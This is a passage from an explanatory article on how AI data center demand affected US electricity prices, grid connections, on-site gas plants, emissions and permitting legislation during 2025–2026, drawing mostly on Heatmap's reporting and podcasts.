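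Speculative requests can also raise prices even if no data center uses the power. An inflated forecast pushes up the price in PJM's capacity auction, and elsewhere ratepayers can end up paying for an unneeded plant. The speculation that Meyer treated as a reason for lower prices could therefore raise them for years first.

Real growth in electricity demand does not always raise prices. Rhodium Group, a research firm, described a state where demand from oil and gas operations and other businesses grew while prices stayed low, partly because utilities could spread fixed costs over more sales.

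Meyer mainly warned that electricity would become more expensive, partly because of AI. The turbine shortage also implied delays for data centers that depended on new gas plants. He did not argue that energy would cap how much AI anyone could build.

Higher prices alone would do little to stop the largest companies. In the gas example, a PJM data center drawing 1 GW all year would pay about $90 million more, a small sum next to the $50 billion Microsoft had planned to spend on data centers in a single year. A household would find an extra $111 much harder to afford.

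### Poles and wires

In *How Electricity Got to Be So Expensive*, published in August 2025, Meyer examined why electricity bills had already risen. A summary in Energy Central's *How Electricity Got So Expensive* attributes much of the increase to the local grid. Transformer prices had nearly doubled since 2019, an increase that came too early for Trump's 2025 tariffs to be the main cause. Storms also added costly repairs. Eleven hurricanes had already made landfall in the United States in the 2020s, compared with 13 in all of the 2010s.

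Meyer and Jenkins returned to the subject in Heatmap's *Utility Regulation Really Sucks* (2025). Distribution, the local network that brings power to homes and businesses, accounted for about 37% of utilities' capital investment in 2019 and 49% in 2023. Over those years, spending on overhead poles, towers and wires rose by about $6 billion, and spending on underground equipment rose by $4 billion.

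Regulation encourages some of this spending. A utility with a monopoly on local wires earns a return on the equipment it installs, so it has little reason to look for a cheaper solution. Restructuring did not change this, because it brought competition only to power plants.

Wright had blamed wind and solar for the higher cost of wires. Meyer replied that almost all of the increase was in local distribution, while a distant wind farm mainly requires long-distance transmission lines. The hosts added that states with more renewable power tend to have slightly lower prices. That correlation is weak evidence, because states with good wind may have cheap electricity for other reasons, but it doesn't support Wright's claim.

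The findings about wires weaken one part of the July article, in which Meyer cited the $29 billion in rate increases as an early sign of trouble in a system short of supply. R Street (2025), a free-market think tank, repeated the figure but pointed to the growing cost of delivering power and said the cost of generating it had trended downward. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group (2026) found that after inflation, electricity prices fell in most states between 2019 and 2024, so most of the country had not been paying for a shortage of power plants.

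In April 2026, Meyer reported that electricity prices had outpaced inflation across the country in 2025, but he singled out PJM as a place where data centers had begun to drive up rates. Energy Central's summary put PJM's added capacity costs at $9.4 billion, or about $140 for each of the 67 million people in its territory, though businesses pay part of that. Rhodium Group found that high capacity prices began to enter new supply contracts in June 2025 and raised prices in mid-Atlantic states. In July, PJM's capacity auction reached the price cap of about $329 per megawatt per day. According to the July 30 episode, the cap would have been $500 if Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had not brought a legal case against PJM, and customers would have paid $8.3 billion more at that price.

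### The October order on large loads

On October 23, 2025, Wright directed FERC to consider rules to speed up grid connections for large loads, which CSIS defines as those over 20 megawatts. Customers would qualify for the proposed fast track if they agreed to use less electricity when the grid was short of power, or if they located next to power plants that operators can turn on when needed, according to Catalyst's *Unpacking DOE's proposal to transform data center interconnection* (2025).

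A flexible customer can connect sooner because the grid needs enough power plants and wires to cover its highest demand, which lasts only a few hours. If a 1 GW data center stopped drawing from the grid for the 100 most strained hours of the year, it would give up about 1% of its grid electricity, and the region would no longer need an extra 1.15 GW of capacity to serve it then. Freed and Clements had called for such flexible connections months earlier, but warned that the rules would be hard to write.

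The order addressed the delay in connecting data centers, while the loss of tax credits made it harder to build the plants that would supply them. Connecting data centers faster without adding supply would increase demand sooner and put more pressure on prices. Developers who brought their own gas plants would add supply, but they first had to find turbines.

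## On-site gas plants, new price data and a changed view of AI demand, 2026

By early 2026, many data center developers had stopped waiting for a grid connection. That February, Peter Freed told Heatmap that on-site gas plants were finally happening, after companies struggled to close deals for them in early 2024. Almost all were what the industry calls "bridge to grid" projects, in which the developer runs the data center on its own gas plant until it gets a grid connection, which may take five to seven years.

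Large gas turbines were still hard to get, so developers also bought small piston engines, simple turbines and turbines derived from aircraft engines. Meyer recalled an earlier belief that only renewables could deliver power quickly. He thought Elon Musk's company xAI had disproved it by showing that a developer could still get gas turbines if it didn't care about polluting an urban neighborhood.

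Small generators also suit data centers because data centers grow in stages. Freed's old rule of thumb was that a site could add about 50 megawatts of computers every 90 days, though he said the pace has since picked up. At the old pace, a 1-gigawatt data center takes about five years to fill, so its owner can add engines as the computers arrive. In the projects he knew, the on-site plant was large enough to cover the whole expected load.

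Once the data center is connected to the grid, the owner can truck the engines to another site, as the generator company VoltaGrid often does. The owner can also keep them as backup, running them for 20 or 30 hours a year, mostly for testing, or share them with the utility. Freed said a data center with 500 megawatts of generators and a 500-megawatt grid connection might grow to 750 megawatts and leave the utility with a plant to use at peak times.

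### Why gas plants need batteries

A gas plant that is available 99% of the time is out of service for about 88 hours a year, while five nines of reliability (99.999%) allows only about five minutes. Data centers have long kept batteries indoors to cover short interruptions, but those batteries last only a minute and a half to five minutes. Developers are now adding lithium-ion batteries that can run for two or four hours.

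Running a 1 GW site for four hours takes 4 GWh of battery storage. That is enough time to start a spare engine when one fails, but not enough to cover a plant that is down for a day. A site with no grid connection therefore needs spare generators as well as batteries.

Meyer said that people in climate circles usually think of batteries as a partner for solar power. Freed said that running a data center on gas and batteries alone already takes complicated engineering, and that most developers saw solar or wind as a further complication. Google was an exception, having bought Intersect Power, a company that plans data center sites around solar and storage with some gas.

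Batteries can also make a data center flexible once it is on the grid. Google has shown that it can cut power use by slowing its computing, but few others have done so at scale. Freed expected most projects to switch to batteries when the grid is strained and keep the computers running normally. A four-hour battery is more useful on a hot August afternoon than during a cold spell that lasts several days.

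### What on-site gas costs and emits

On-site fossil fuel plants are "enormously expensive to run", according to Heatmap. Part of the reason is that small engines waste fuel. Suppose one burns nine million Btu per megawatt-hour, compared with seven million for an efficient gas plant. With gas at $4 per million Btu, a data center drawing 1 GW all year would spend $315 million on fuel instead of $245 million. It would also have to buy engines, spares and batteries.

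Developers accept this because electricity is a small part of what they spend. Rhodium Group estimated that rules in a 2026 permitting bill could double data centers' energy costs and raise total project costs by 10%, which implies that energy is only about a tenth of the total. Leaving chips idle for years without a grid connection would probably cost their owner more.

Burning a million Btu of gas releases about 53 kilograms of carbon dioxide. The small engines in the example would emit about 4.2 million metric tons a year, compared with 3.2 million for the efficient plant, not counting methane leaks. Connecting to the grid would not avoid all these emissions, because gas plants often supply the extra power when demand rises. But a grid can add wind and solar over time, while a private gas plant burns gas until its owner replaces it.

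Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta have public clean energy commitments, which they can meet partly by adding clean power elsewhere on the grid. Other AI companies have promised less. Later in 2026, Heatmap reported that Anthropic had not announced any clean power purchase agreements. According to data from the market intelligence company Cleanview, Anthropic's data centers had a higher average carbon intensity than those of any competitor except xAI. Anthropic did join a $915 million fund to buy carbon removal.

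In May 2026, Meyer spoke with Josh Parker, Nvidia's head of sustainability, about whether AI had cut emissions so far and what Nvidia does for both clean energy and fossil fuel companies. In the discussion, published by Heatmap as *Nvidia’s Case for Why AI Will Cut Emissions*, Parker was very optimistic about AI's ability to reduce emissions.

For that optimism to prove right, AI has to save more carbon elsewhere than its data centers add. The 1 GW site above would have to save roughly 4 million metric tons a year to break even, counting only savings that would not have happened without AI. Nvidia's work with fossil fuel companies complicates the calculation, because software that makes drilling cheaper can increase how much gas people burn. A gas plant's emissions are much easier to measure than the savings, so a company that sells AI chips has a lot of room to choose favorable assumptions.

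### How much the grid still matters

On-site gas weakens the claim that the grid limits AI, since a company can pay for its own power plant instead of waiting for a grid connection. The evidence for this was still thin in late 2026. Companies had announced more than 150 GW of on-site gas plants, but only about 5 GW was operating and another 16 GW was under construction, according to Heatmap. Meyer expected much of it to be built eventually, but told a guest on Heatmap's podcast in November that "there's less of it that's been built than people thought would get built".

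Another view is that the country already has enough electricity but has trouble delivering it. Freed partly supports this. He said the grid has energy to spare in most hours and runs short on "an August afternoon or a December morning". Some utilities have room on their wires for a large data center but lack the capacity commitments to cover it at peak times. A customer can then bring its own capacity, from batteries, solar plants or households that are paid to use less power. Freed had thought such cases would be rare and admitted he was wrong.

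Elsewhere, the problem is the transmission grid. Ray Long, head of the American Council on Renewable Energy, told Heatmap that the country needed 166 GW of new power over four years, about half of it for data centers and AI, and that the current grid couldn't handle it. He wanted transmission lines built first. The council's members would profit from those lines, which open distant markets to wind and solar.

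Long's figures also weaken the idea that electricity is already plentiful. Spare energy at night can serve the first flexible data centers, but each new one uses up some of it. Freed likewise said that flexibility eventually "stops working unless you add more energy to the system". So the delivery view describes the 2026 grid fairly well, but it is much less useful for understanding a grid that has to serve another 80 GW of data centers.

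### What the price data show

Heatmap and MIT launched the Electricity Price Hub in April 2026. It tracks both local rates and bills, and splits the price into generation, transmission and distribution. Meyer and Brian Deese, a former White House economic adviser, used it to distinguish places where data centers raise prices from places where storms or power lines do.

Suppose two utilities each raise their rates by two cents per kilowatt-hour. If the first increase is all in generation, the likely causes are expensive gas or a shortage of power plants, which data centers can make worse. If the second is all in distribution, storm repairs and new poles are more plausible. The split narrows the possible causes but doesn't identify the cause. Gas exports and data centers can both raise generation costs for the same customers, and a utility may also build new transmission lines for a data center.

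PJM is the clearest case of data centers raising prices, because their demand pushed up prices in its capacity auction. In much of the country, local wires and storms caused more of the increase. Meyer's July 2025 warning was therefore right about the direction of prices, but AI was only one of the causes, and its effect varied greatly by region.

Kay, Reaser and Taylor estimated that data centers raised wholesale electricity prices by 2% to 6% on average. Household bills rise by a smaller percentage because they also include wires and other fixed costs. If wholesale energy makes up half of a bill, a 2% to 6% increase raises the bill by 1% to 3%. A household that pays $1,800 a year would pay $18 to $54 more.

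In PJM, where customers also pay for capacity, the effect can be larger. Multi-year supply contracts can delay it. An average across regions is a poor guide to the effect in a place with many data centers and few spare power plants.

Electricity bills have risen much faster than this estimate could explain. In competitive congressional districts held by Republicans, September bills rose by a median of 21% between 2024 and 2026, according to Heatmap's *The Battleground Districts Where Electricity Bills Have Surged the Most* (2026). A 3% effect would be only a seventh of that increase. General inflation accounts for some of the increase, and hotter weather may too.

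High prices should attract new power plants, but investors have to believe that the prices will last. Meyer discussed this with Jane Flegal, a former White House climate official, on Heatmap's podcast. In the early 2000s, he said, Wall Street paid for new plants because it expected prices to rise. Many of those investments failed after the Great Recession, cheap shale gas and flat demand. Texas kept growing and building plants. A developer there might sell half of a plant's output to a customer under contract and the rest at whatever price the market offers.

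Flegal pointed to costs on electricity bills that no power plant can reduce, such as wildfire expenses in California and state efficiency programs. She suggested that taxpayers could cover some of the social programs that ratepayers now fund. This would make electricity cheaper without adding supply, though people would still pay for the programs through taxes.

### Forecasts and measured demand

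BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, raised its forecast of data center demand in 2035 from 106 GW to 194 GW. The higher figure is about 40% of today's average US power draw. But PJM lowered its outlook in January 2026.

Measured growth in data center demand has been large but well below the pace needed to meet the BloombergNEF forecast. US electricity sales rose by about 2% in 2025, and data centers accounted for half of the increase, or roughly 42 TWh. That equals almost 5 GW of continuous demand. Data centers were probably drawing less than 30 GW on average by then. To reach 194 GW by 2035, they would have to add more than 16 GW a year, over three times as much as in 2025.

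Grid statistics may also miss part of the demand. Meyer suggested to Freed that AI's growth would show up in gas consumption before electricity figures, and Freed agreed, saying that fully private gas plants don't report their output to anybody. The 5 GW of on-site gas operating in late 2026 could produce up to 44 TWh a year. If none of that appears in the statistics, the undercount could be about as large as the measured increase in demand from data centers in 2025.

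Data center construction has fallen behind schedule. In June 2026, Heatmap's daily newsletter cited a JPMorgan analysis that found more than 60% of the capacity due in 2027 had yet to break ground. Shortages of equipment and labor caused part of the delay. The newsletter suggested that local opposition might also contribute, because developers pursue several sites at once and now lose more of them. These delays make near-term forecasts of power demand look too high, even if AI companies want all the power the forecasts assume.

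In March 2026, Koomey and four coauthors published a guide for regulators on separating fact from fiction in data center forecasts, as he notes in *MIT processor database just released*.

### Meyer looks back

Meyer had begun to revise his view well before November. In the February interview, he recalled that two years earlier nobody had known whether the demand would appear, partly because Nvidia was announcing chips that needed 90% or even 99% less electricity. Those chips were now spreading, he said, but electricity demand was still growing. Freed told him that the Jevons paradox was holding, because AI use was growing faster than the efficiency of chips and algorithms.

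In Heatmap's November 23 episode, *How AI Ate the American Economy*, Meyer said that AI and its energy use had since "exploded onto the American economy". He still called his reasons for doubt, which he had taken from the Koomey interview, rational. As evidence of the change, he cited the IEA's latest World Energy Outlook, which predicts that computing's energy demand will double worldwide by 2030, with AI data centers accounting for 75% of the increase. He called a new industrial-scale source of demand "a huge deal for the global economy".

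The IEA's figure is a forecast, the kind of evidence Meyer had learned to distrust in 2024, but it is a fairly cautious one. Doubling in five years requires growth of about 15% a year, and data centers' electricity use already grew 12% a year between 2017 and 2023. The measured increase in 2025 is a better reason to change one's mind, because it has already happened.

Meyer's guest was Allison Clements, the former FERC commissioner who had worked with Freed on the problem of speculative requests. For her own Heatmap podcast, *Load Bearing*, she had spent months asking regulators, utility executives, developers and activists whether anyone could build data centers responsibly. By then, Meyer and Clements took the demand for granted and discussed how to manage it.

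### The midterm elections

In Heatmap's *The Anti-Utility Election* (2026), Meyer named power companies among the biggest losers of the November 2026 midterms, which Democrats won heavily. His examples included Adam Hamilton, the newly elected Democratic senator from Kansas, who had campaigned for competitive bidding on transmission projects. Utilities that lost the bidding would lose the return on those lines.

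Investors seemed less worried. Two days after the election, the S&P 500 fell almost 4.4%, but a Vanguard index of utilities fell less than 1%, and shares in the monopoly utilities Duke and Southern Company rose. Meyer found this surprising, but it is weak evidence against his view because investors often keep utility shares when they sell riskier ones.

Heatmap's *Where Rising Electricity Prices Showed Up in the Blue Wave* (2026) found that congressional seats were more likely to change hands in states where electricity bills had risen fastest. This doesn't prove that higher bills changed how people voted, since those states may have had closer races to begin with. Still, candidates acted as if bills mattered. Meyer said protecting ratepayers was the top policy Democrats had campaigned on in the contested Senate states.

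### The permitting bill

Congress soon took up some of the same issues in the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The bill would require utilities and grid operators to plan and build a much larger transmission network. It would also make data centers pay upfront for the grid upgrades they need, so other customers would not bear the cost if a project failed. Data centers would have to report their energy use to the federal government, and those reports could fill the gap in the statistics left by on-site gas plants.

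Other parts of the bill help gas by limiting states' power to block pipelines under the Clean Water Act, which would make it easier to supply on-site plants. The bill would therefore speed up both routes to power, the grid and on-site gas, and let developers choose between them. The grid might become the faster route again, but the new charges would make it more expensive for data centers.

Abbie Dillen, president of the environmental law group Earthjustice, supported the transmission section but opposed the bill. She told Meyer on Heatmap's podcast on November 25 that its "project certainty" rules would stop a future president from revoking permits the Trump administration had granted, even for a harmful mine. Meyer asked why opponents of an offshore wind farm couldn't use the same argument to demand the power to cancel its permits. Dillen answered that permits issued under the Trump administration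 might well be illegal. She had already argued that the bill would do nothing for the wind projects Trump had stalled.

They also disagreed about gas. Dillen called the pipeline provisions a package for AI companies and cited an Earthjustice estimate of 177 GW of gas plants for data centers. Meyer thought the bill would do far more for transmission than for gas, because gas pipelines already had a federal route to approval and power lines did not. Whether he is right depends on how quickly each gets built, since a pipeline expansion could serve a data center within a few years, while a new long-distance power line may take much longer.

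Dillen expected a better deal from the next Congress. Meyer doubted it, predicting that opponents would attack any transmission bill as a gift to data centers. He said he had long called for permitting reform but had not urged Congress to pass this particular bill.

The House passed the permitting bill on December 1, 2026, by 249 votes to 176, according to Focal News' *House Sends Sweeping Environmental Permitting Overhaul to Trump's Desk* (2026). The Senate had already approved it, so it went to Trump for his signature. The vote split Democrats, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026). Clean energy and fossil fuel advocates found common ground in the bill, while many environmental groups warned of disaster, according to Gearino and Lavelle's *Permitting Bill Clears Congress Amid Deep Divisions* (2026). The White House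 celebrated the bill's passage in *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades* (2026).

The bill does not change local zoning, and local permits are now the biggest obstacle for data centers, according to Heatmap. Its commercial data service counted more than 100 projects, with over $260 billion in proposed investment, that developers had canceled in 2026 after significant local opposition. Towns and counties can still refuse a data center even if its developer has a gas plant ready or a place on the grid.
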